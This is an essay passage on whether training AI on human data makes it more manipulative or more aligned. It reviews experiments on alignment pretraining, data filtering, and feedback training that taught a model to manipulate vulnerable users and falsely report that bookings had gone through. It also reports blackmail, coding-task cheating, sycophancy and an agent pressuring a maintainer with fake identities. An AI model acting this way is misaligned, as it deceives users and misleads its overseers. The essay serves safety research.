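A simple calculation shows one reason to be wary of it. Suppose one in every thousand writers whom the base model imitates is a con man, and that reward training makes the model always write as the con man would. No message is then more than 1,000 times as likely as it was under the base model, so the divergence from the base model is at most

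*D* = log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10 bits

for the whole conversation, however long it is. Spread over 1,000 tokens, that is about 0.01 bits per token, which is a very small penalty. The con man's writing is human writing, so a model can stay close to the human range while moving to its worst part.

### Knowing what people value, and caring about it

The main reply to the optimists is that a system can know what people value without caring about it. Training corrects a model that wrongly predicts that the woman would be glad to lose her father's photographs, but not one that correctly predicts her grief and is indifferent to it. More training therefore reliably improves a model's knowledge of our values, but its own aims could be almost anything that produces the right answers. *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* expects that future AI will easily predict what people want while caring about something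 else.

Some of Pope and Belrose's other critics accept that AI can learn what humans value. Sam Marks, in a comment on Byrnes's reply, agrees that AI can faithfully imitate human value judgements. The disagreement is about whether those judgements will govern what the system does.

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares ask whether learning from people's records gives an AI system a better chance of caring about what people care about, and answer "Yes, but this doesn’t help much." They compare this to asking monkeys at typewriters to produce only the first act of *Hamlet*, with their typing errors corrected, instead of the complete works of Shakespeare. The monkeys become astronomically more likely to succeed, but the task is still hopeless. Human data makes concepts such as kindness and friendship more prominent in an AI system, and some of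 its drives may become tangled up with them, but Yudkowsky and Soares consider caring about people in exactly the right way to be a very narrow target.

The comparison to monkeys typing *Hamlet* assumes much of what it is meant to support. Monkeys type at random, while training adjusts a model after every batch of text, so the two could have very different chances of producing one specific result. The range of safe motives may also be wider than the comparison suggests. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that safety depends mostly on an AI system's motives for rejecting rogue actions, and that these need not be especially human-like. A system that refuses to deceive its operators or resist shutdown doesn't also need the right view of friendship. That makes safe AI easier to build, but it doesn't show that current training produces it.

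The distinction between knowing and caring also weakens the case for danger. If a model can learn from love letters without coming to love anyone, it can also learn from fraudulent emails without wanting to defraud anyone. Someone who thinks human data teaches models to manipulate but not to be kind needs to explain why the two differ.

One fairly good reason is that a system with almost any aim that conflicts with ours could use manipulation to achieve it, but would have little use for real kindness. Knowledge of manipulation is therefore dangerous under many different bad aims, while knowledge of kindness makes a system safer only if its aims are already good. But this danger depends on the system having a conflicting aim, and human data alone doesn't give it one.

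### Alien drives or human vices?

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), a criticism of Yudkowsky and Soares by the founders of the AI company Mechanize, is about whether today's models show signs of such aims. Yudkowsky and Soares listed six kinds of alarming behaviour as evidence that AI systems have alien drives. Their examples included a Claude model that resorted to blackmail, another Claude model that cheated on coding tasks, and a ChatGPT update that made the chatbot extremely sycophantic.

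Barnett and his co-founders reply that all six are "distinctly human, not alien", since people also blackmail, cheat and flatter. They add that such behaviour is rare, and that millions of people use these systems every day without catching them plotting. Without specific evidence, it would be silly to suppose that a colleague who brings home-made biscuits to the office plans to poison everyone.

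Like Pope, they reject the comparison between training and evolution and think training is more like how a person learns. Someone who grows up where everybody condemns lending at interest, for example, will very probably condemn it too. On this view, developers get roughly what they train for.

Their point about human behaviour is right, but it is only limited reassurance about human data. If blackmail is a human habit and a model picked it up from us, then human data made that model more dangerous. A commenter on a copy of the essay adds that aims can be harmful without being alien, since a single human who became superintelligent would also be a serious risk. The rarity of bad behaviour is better evidence for the optimists because it counts against the idea that today's training usually produces hostile systems. However, people mostly see these systems in situations where a hostile one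 would gain nothing by revealing its hostility.

Byrnes has a different worry about the optimistic case. He thinks almost all of Pope and Belrose's essay would have to be dropped if developers trained future AI very differently. In a comment on the reply, Belrose denies that their arguments need future AI to resemble a language model, and says they hold as long as developers can adjust the system's internals directly. That may be true of the arguments about control, but the early ethical code comes from human text. A system that learned mostly from other sources would have less of it, however easily its developers could adjust it.

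### Reading about AI changes how AI behaves

Experiments can test part of this dispute. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four language models that differed only in their training text about AI. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and learned from about 550 billion tokens. The first learned from ordinary text, mostly from the web. For the second, the researchers removed about 9% of the material to filter out discussion of AI and hostile non-human minds such as HAL 9000. The other two learned from the ordinary text plus about 1% of extra documents in which AI systems faced difficult choices. The systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

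The researchers then told each model that it was an AI and asked it to choose between two actions in thousands of short scenarios. In one, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The table gives the share of bad choices before post-training. The extra documents covered situations like those in the first set of questions but not those in the second.

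| What the model read about AI | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text with AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Random guessing would give 50%, so the model that read about badly behaved AI showed no overall preference for bad actions. The good examples had a much clearer effect, which also carried over to questions the documents didn't cover.

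The difference remained after all four models went through the same post-training and the researchers asked them to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model whose base training included documents about well-behaved AI made the bad choice 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model whose base training used only ordinary text. Adding the good documents only in the last tenth of base training gave most of the benefit. Including these documents lowered average scores on general tests of ability by 2 to 4 percentage points.

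But after post-training, the model that had read about badly behaved AI made fewer bad choices than the one that had read only ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early examples of bad behaviour may make such behaviour easier to find and correct during post-training. If so, removing everything unpleasant from the training text could be a mistake. They do see a case for removing some material, such as detailed accounts of how people monitor a model's reasoning, which could help a model work out when someone is watching.

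These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a model gains only knowledge from what it reads, like the actress who learns to predict what drunks will do but stays sober. Reading about AI systems changed the models' choices when the researchers gave them the role of an AI system. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that only the models' predictions about a character called "an AI assistant" had changed. But companies sell that character, so its choices matter even if they come only from predictions.

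The results are mixed for the fifth step. Human writing about AI raised the rate of bad choices from 31% to 45%. Other AI models, not people, wrote the documents that lowered the rate to 9%. The study didn't test what models learn from examples of human kindness or fraud, which make up far more of human data than writing about AI does.

The models were also small, and they were tested on choosing between two written options, which is much easier than behaving well through a long task. The researchers trained each model only once and didn't use the now-common training on checkable tasks. Using good examples also didn't prevent a known problem, in which training a model on one narrow kind of harmful behaviour makes it misbehave more widely.

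Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) want to go further than adding 1% of good examples. They propose redesigning all of the training text so that a model learns values along with everything else. Among other changes, they would rewrite material in the first person and present information as lived experience. They call this "model raising", as opposed to model training.

### Training on approval

Ratings are also human data, and they can reward manipulation directly. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, made this argument in 2022 using an imagined, very capable model named Alex. Alex first learns to predict and imitate people, then learns to earn high ratings from them on many kinds of task. To do these tasks well, it needs to understand people, including its raters.

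Honest, useful work usually gets the best rating, but raters sometimes make mistakes and rate a misleading answer higher. Suppose they judge correctly in 98 tasks out of 100 and prefer a convincing falsehood to the truth in the other two. A model that always tells the truth scores 98 points, while one that always gives raters what they will approve of scores 100. Training therefore favours the second model, whose strategy Cotra calls "playing the training game". Even if raters never made a mistake, the honest model would only tie with it.

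Cotra argued that this would more likely than not end in an AI takeover, assuming that companies race ahead, that they take only basic safety measures, and that this kind of training is enough to produce extremely capable systems. She made the first two assumptions to make the problem clear and did not claim that they were true.

Better-informed raters are only a partial remedy, because a model can still learn to say whatever the best-informed raters believe. In *Appendices*, on the blog Cold Takes, Cotra considers having people who know the Earth is round rate what the model tells people who think it is flat, so that the model learns not to humour the flat-earthers. But if the medieval Church had trained an AI system and let only its finest scholars rate it, the system would have learned to say what those scholars believed, even where they were wrong.

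She has a similar doubt about traps, in which developers give a model a chance to cheat and punish it if it does. Traps would make the model more cautious but also teach it to look for signs that a chance to cheat is real. To change her mind, researchers would have to predict repeatedly and correctly that models would fail to use skills that training rewards. For example, they might reward a model for approaching red objects and correctly predict that it will approach purple ones instead.

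The argument has a gap, because training can reward only behaviour that a model tries. A model that enters post-training with honest habits might never try telling convincing falsehoods, and so never learn that training rewards them. Tice and colleagues hope that better pretraining could help in this way.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, give reason for doubt. They took an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that standard safety training had already made almost entirely well behaved, and trained it to get good feedback from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, users talked about personal problems, and some gave a thumbs-up when the chatbot encouraged a harmful habit. In another, the chatbot had to book a ticket with a tool that had stopped working, and users disliked hearing about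 the error.

Within a few rounds of training, the model learned to encourage the harmful habits and to claim that failed bookings had gone through. Even when only 2% of the users with personal problems rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise those users from descriptions of them as, for example, gullible or dependent on the chatbot. It encouraged them and gave everyone else sensible advice.

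The researchers tried two main remedies. Mixing in safety examples did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Having another model screen out harmful conversations before training often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot learned to talk users out of their trips instead of lying to them. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language mostly failed to detect the problem, and they showed no change in the version where 2% of users were exploitable.

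The experiment also gives reason to doubt that readable reasoning will reveal bad behaviour. When the model wrote out its reasoning, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. The reasoning included some talk of influencing people, but usually with a kind explanation. Williams and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, and note that such text may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

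The model presumably learned to recognise gullible people from human writing, and the feedback rewarded it for using that ability. But the users were simulated, and the researchers decided which of them would reward harmful advice. The experiment shows that feedback from a small vulnerable group can be enough to teach a model targeted manipulation, but not how often this happens with real users.

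OpenAI had a milder version of the problem with real users in April 2025. After an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT began to flatter people and praise bad ideas, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which seems to have weakened the training signals that had kept flattery in check. That reward explains the flattery without much need to appeal to the model's drives, though Yudkowsky and Soares count the episode as evidence of alien drives and Barnett and his co-founders count it as evidence of human ones. The flattery was easy to spot because nearly everyone got it. If the model had flattered only the 2% of users who responded best, OpenAI might have taken much longer to notice.

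Models can also manipulate people without being asked. In the Google DeepMind experiments, Gemini sometimes used manipulative tactics even when instructed not to deceive anyone. In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that an AI agent had used fake identities to pressure a software maintainer, who refused.

Developers could respond to Cotra's argument by relying less on ratings and more on tasks with checkable answers, where there is no rater to manipulate. But an agent rewarded for finishing a job may still have a reason to manipulate other people, such as a colleague who won't approve a change or a customer who won't sign. If pressure or a lie gets the job done and only the result is checked, training will reward that behaviour, and human records contain many examples of both.

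## Could capable AI be built without learning about people?

If learning about people makes AI better at manipulating them, one remedy is to build AI that doesn't learn about people. Chalmers wanted to keep information about people from simulated minds, though he doubted that anyone could withhold all of it. Later proposals are more modest. The system would be very good at science or engineering but poor at understanding minds.

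### The behaviorist genie

Eliezer Yudkowsky's version is the "behaviorist genie". *Behaviorist genie*, an entry on the explanatory website Arbital, defines it as an AI that avoids modelling minds in more detail than an approved class of models allows. For example, its designers might let it assume that people leave a building by the nearest exit, but not work out what would frighten a particular guard into leaving early. "Genie" is Nick Bostrom's term for an AI that carries out limited tasks for its user, and behaviorism was a school of psychology that studied what animals do without speculating about their minds.

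The restriction had five aims. One was to keep the AI from manipulating its programmers. Two others were to keep it from creating simulated minds that could suffer, either when predicting humans or during other calculations. The last two were to keep the AI from modelling distant superintelligences or alien civilisations, and to make it somewhat harder for the AI to improve itself.

To build capable AI that doesn't learn about people, developers would need to know whenever it was modelling a human, including when it was modelling something humans partly affect, such as the price of copper, the traffic on a bridge or the height of a door handle. They would also need a test that recognises computations that are definitely not people. The test would need to have no loopholes but still pass enough computations for the AI to function. If the AI could modify itself, these restrictions would have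 to keep working after it did.

Arbital also describes a simpler design, in which the AI can't improve itself and its workings are fully known. People could then approve each new subject before the AI thought about it. But if it proposed a new human-related subject every second, they would have to check 86,400 requests a day.

The entry describes this restriction as very severe. An AI that can't think about minds can't help much with working out what people value or making other AI systems safe. It could still understand material objects and technology extremely well, which might be enough for some important achievements.

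A commenter on the entry thought the idea too improbable to be worth much attention. The commenter wrote that it would be shocking if people gave up so much usefulness for safety, and argued that a system that becomes dangerous as soon as it thinks about people has a deep flaw that will probably cause trouble anyway. This is a good objection if the worry is a system with hostile aims. It is weaker against the AI transit planner, which can learn what its inspectors like to see without having hostile aims.

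### Training in generated worlds

Kumar and Garrabrant, who used the transit planner to argue for caution about human models, suggested an approach closer to existing practice. Developers could train an AI in automatically generated virtual worlds, without human text or video. They also wanted more safety research that doesn't rely on human models, such as ways to measure a system's side effects without asking people whether they mind. They thought developers should decide early whether to model humans, because it should be done very well if it is a good idea and otherwise not at all.

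They listed four difficulties themselves. One is that even if a system could prove any theorem or manufacture objects atom by atom, it isn't obvious how its owners would use this to bring about a good future. Another is that people usually leave out something they care about when they write down an objective. Letting the machine work out what they meant would help, but this seems to require a model of people. A third is that copying human thinking may be the best way to do some tasks, and it may be hard to do this without also picking up a lot about human preferences.

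The fourth difficulty is that even abstract tasks reveal information about the people who set them. The specification for a transit system has to contain some information about its passengers. If it calls for lifts, handrails and few trains at three in the morning, it reveals that some passengers can't climb stairs, that passengers can fall when a train brakes, and that most of them sleep at night. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that puzzles also contain information about their designers, especially if the designers adapted them from practical human problems. The arrangement of a room can reveal preferences too. For example, an unbroken vase in a busy corridor suggests that people have taken care not to knock it over.

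How much these leaks matter depends on what they reveal about people. Knowing the height of a handrail would do little to help a system deceive a security guard. A system trained in a generated world with other agents might learn something more useful, such as how agents in general respond to rewards, threats and false information. Garrabrant later said that thinking about agents in general was already scary, though less so than thinking about humans. Experiments by Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the difference might be large. Their adversary learned much less about steering a simulated person from practising on a standard learning algorithm than from practising on a model built from human data.

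### Shah's objections

Rohin Shah, who discussed human models with Garrabrant in 2021, had already objected to the essay on the grounds that a useful system needs a lot of information about what people want. He measured this in bits, each of which halves the number of behaviours a system might adopt. With *N* possible behaviours and *b* bits of information, the number left is

*N* / 2^*b*.

Picking one transit plan from a million takes about 20 bits of information. A general rule, such as preferring plans that change little else, supplies only a few of those bits. If it supplied five, about 31,000 plans would remain.

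Shah concluded that the most useful systems will be those that obtain the most information about what people want and interpret it correctly. Such systems will understand people very well, and will therefore have the problems that Kumar and Garrabrant described. He illustrated the difference in performance by comparing a simple rule-based voice assistant with Samantha, the AI companion in the film *Her*. Developers could give up that much performance only if the whole world agreed to, or if one developer was far enough ahead to act alone. Even then, the leading developer's AI couldn't predict how society would respond to a plan, so people would have to make those predictions themselves.

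This argument is convincing about usefulness, but information about what people want is different from information about how to fool them. A developer could in principle supply plenty of information about passengers' needs and very little about inspectors' blind spots. This is difficult because most records of people contain both kinds of information.

Shah's second objection was that keeping a system ignorant of people isn't worth giving up human oversight, which Shah thought could make AI much safer. A system may learn little about people if they judge only its results, such as whether a bridge design holds the load, but if they also judge how it reasoned, it learns what sort of reasoning they approve of. Shah had started with a stronger claim about how little such systems would learn, but accepted this point when Garrabrant pressed it in their conversation. Garrabrant still wanted to explore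 systems that don't need oversight of their reasoning.

Thirdly, Shah argued that how much a system models people depends mainly on its task, and much less on where its feedback comes from. In his illustration, which used made-up numbers, feedback on reasoning might multiply the information about humans in a physics system by ten, but increase it by only about 1% in a sales or marketing system, which has to learn about people anyway. He therefore favoured directing AI towards physics and engineering rather than sales and marketing, though he was sceptical of research on avoiding human models. His example of scientific AI that doesn't model people was AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins.

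He was less confident that an AI's ignorance of people would remain a safeguard as systems improved. A somewhat superhuman scientific AI that knew nothing about people probably couldn't plan a successful deception. But a far more capable one, if it had goals, might seek more resources, discover that people control those resources, and learn about people very quickly.

### Garrabrant's answers

Garrabrant agreed that developers shouldn't rely on such systems forever, because somebody eventually has to get human values into the future. He hoped that a system that knew only science could do something important enough in the meantime. Developers might turn a scientific problem into one with clear rules, as Go has, and let the system practise on it. He mentioned better brain scanning as a possible goal, but admitted he didn't know how to get there from a program that solves equations.

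He thought it moderately probable that such systems would be significantly easier to make safe, mainly because an overseer could treat any thought about people as a warning sign. He saw only a small chance that they would be enough to save the world. He still thought this chance justified some research, because few people were working on the idea and its risks were different in kind from those of systems that model humans, so one set of risks might be manageable even if the other was not.

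Neither Shah nor Garrabrant expected the approach to succeed. Shah thought plans relying on human oversight were more than a hundred times as likely to work, so he wanted to put the effort there. Garrabrant was pessimistic about those plans too, so an unlikely alternative looked better to him.

Shah was right that developers would find human feedback too convenient to give up. The leading language models are also trained first on human text. This is evidence of what is easy and profitable to build, but not of which kind of system is safer.

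### Removing one subject from the training text

A less drastic option is to train a model on human text but leave out a dangerous subject. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that this can work for narrow technical subjects.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models from learning facts about biology that could be related to biological threats. They removed every document that contained at least two suspicious terms from a list they made, which took out 8.4% of the documents in the main part of training and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. In a gentler version, a small language model checked the flagged documents in the final stage and kept those that looked harmless, which reduced the share removed there to about 5%. The checker used less than 1% of the computing power used in training.

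The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of unrelated knowledge and common sense. On questions about the removed biology, they did no better than chance when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives.

The filtered models did not easily relearn the removed knowledge, even when the researchers trained them on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out. Safeguards that other researchers add after training typically fail after a few hundred steps of such training, but the filtering remained effective for 10,000. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text undid the other safeguards but had no effect on the filtered models. However, O'Brien and colleagues point out that 10,000 steps is not a large number, and that anyone able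 to run 100 could probably run many more. They think the main obstacle would be finding enough good text to train on.

Giving the model a document to read was a much easier way around the filter. When the researchers supplied the summary of a relevant paper with each question, the filtered models could use it to answer. Another safeguard, which scrambles a model's processing of dangerous topics, prevented this, but no combination of safeguards they tried withstood both the extra training and the documents. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of safety methods, also warns that a model can find what developers kept out of its training by searching online.

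### Removing medicine word by word

Deleting whole documents is crude, because a dangerous sentence may appear in an otherwise harmless article. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, and tried to remove a model's knowledge of it without damaging its knowledge of biology. The most effective version replaced medical words with a "hidden" marker and did not train the model to predict them.

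Rathi and Radford's largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, became so bad at predicting medical text that an unfiltered model could have matched it with about 1/7,000 of the training computation. For a model trained with whole documents removed, the figure was about 1/30. The word-by-word method slightly reduced the model's knowledge of biology but did not noticeably affect more distant subjects. It also became more effective as models grew. They warn that this trend might reverse in much larger models, which could learn a subject from the few examples the filter misses.

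In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined document filtering with active suppression. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed medical documents, which made the model worse at predicting them. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers each model needed before it could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. The table gives the results for models with about a billion parameters. The last column shows how much worse each model was than the unfiltered model at biology questions.

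| Method | Tokens needed to recover | Damage to biology |
|---|---|---|
| Removing documents | 0.10 million | 0.44 |
| Removing individual tokens | 0.23 million | 1.01 |
| Removing documents, then suppressing medicine after training | 0.15 million | 1.13 |
| Removing documents and suppressing medicine during training | 2.09 million | 0.59 |

Even after the twentyfold improvement, the model needed only 2.09 million tokens, about as much text as twenty novels. After document filtering alone, it needed about one novel's worth. These figures look much worse than the 300 million tokens in the biology experiment, partly because the tests were different. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical papers, and a model can improve at that by picking up the papers' vocabulary and style. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether models could answer questions correctly. In both experiments,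 filtering made the subject harder to relearn, but not impossible.

### Why psychology is harder to filter

Knowledge of dangerous biology comes from a small share of documents, many of which contain telltale words, whereas knowledge of people is spread throughout ordinary writing. A recipe with the line "don't worry if it looks curdled" shows that cooks worry, and an invoice marked "second reminder" shows that customers put off paying.

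Filtering is less practical when the unwanted information is spread through much of the training set. Suppose, for illustration, that a training set of 10 trillion tokens contains 1% virology, and a filter finds 99% of it. The filter removes 99 billion tokens and leaves 1 billion. Now suppose 60% of the same text reveals something about how people think. An equally accurate filter would remove nearly 6 trillion tokens, more than half the training set, and still leave 60 billion from which the model could learn about people.

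Even a small amount of remaining text about people may be enough for a model to learn from. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, picked up some basic French from phrases quoted in English documents. A model could presumably learn something about gossip from similarly small amounts of it.

It would also be hard to decide what to remove. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) calls getting good labels at scale a critical challenge for filtering any subject. Experts can mostly agree on whether a paragraph is about viruses, but they might disagree on whether a polite email from a landlord is manipulative. An alternative is to concentrate the unwanted knowledge in one part of a model during training and then delete that part. If the unwanted knowledge is psychology, the deleted part might include much of what the model needs to understand a request.

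O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small set of documents, but not for general tendencies, such as producing toxic text, that require no precise knowledge. Other researchers who filtered out toxic text found that their models were sometimes easier to manipulate into bad behaviour. Skill with people seems to involve both knowledge and general habits. A filter might remove a fraudster's script for deceiving bank customers, but the model could still learn how to sound trustworthy from ordinary letters.

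A small first test would be to train models on text with and without words such as "know" and "believe", then compare their performance on theory-of-mind tests. Hu and colleagues discuss a proposal to do this, but nobody appears to have published the result. If removing those words made little difference, it would suggest that models can learn about beliefs from descriptions of what people do, such as someone coming back and looking for his book in the wrong place.

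A narrower target would be more practical, such as the accounts of AI monitoring that Tice and colleagues saw a case for removing. These documents cover a specific subject, and Rathi and Radford expect their method to extend to such material. Removing them could leave a system knowing less about the people responsible for checking it, but wouldn't make it bad at understanding people in general.

Commercial developers have had other priorities when filtering training data. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes the training of a language model, mentions removing duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal data, and leaves filters tailored to individual harms to future work. Removing a customer's address from a complaint protects the customer's privacy, but the remaining text can still teach a model how angry customers write.

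### Does synthetic data change the argument?

Developers also train models on AI-written text and on tasks that a program can score. If these replaced most human data, the argument that human data makes AI dangerous might seem less convincing.

How much synthetic text teaches a model about people depends on its subject. A program could generate millions of geometry problems that contain almost no information about people. But synthetic text can also teach a model about people more directly than ordinary writing does. *Mind2Dialogue* (2026) describes a method for making models better at understanding people, which simulates users' mental states and uses them to generate training conversations. The assistant that writes the example answers has information about the user that a real assistant would have to guess.

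Training on tasks with checkable answers might teach a model less about people, because there is no rater whose taste it can learn. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) compared models that reason at length before answering, such as DeepSeek-R1, with similar models that don't. Models are commonly taught to reason this way by training on checkable tasks. On three theory-of-mind tests, the reasoning models generally did no better, and their mistakes were concentrated in their longest answers. But the title of another paper, *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, states a more favourable conclusion, so it is unclear whether learning to reason about mathematics or code also makes a model better at understanding people.

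But a task can have a checkable answer and still be about people. The question of where Sean will look for his book has one correct answer, so a program can score it. *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (2025) describes training models on such questions, both by rewarding correct answers and by showing them examples. Training on examples was enough for good scores, which suggests that models can pass these tests without reasoning step by step about anyone's beliefs. A company could also score an AI sales agent automatically by counting completed sales, and the agent would then learn about customers from their responses.

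These newer methods also usually come after pretraining on human text, so a language model has already learned a great deal about people before it starts practising on code or mathematics. Long practice might weaken some of that knowledge, as it did for the Diplomacy agent DNVI, but nobody has shown that training on scored tasks removes a language model's understanding of people.

The argument would be much weaker if developers built a generally capable system entirely from generated worlds and scored tasks, as AlphaGo Zero learned Go without human games. Such a system would begin with little knowledge of how to manipulate people, but it would also lack the moral judgements that optimists hope AI will absorb from human writing. It would probably soon learn about people if it had to work with them. The filtered models could use biology papers they had never seen in training, and a system that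 could read its colleagues' emails might learn about those colleagues in much the same way.
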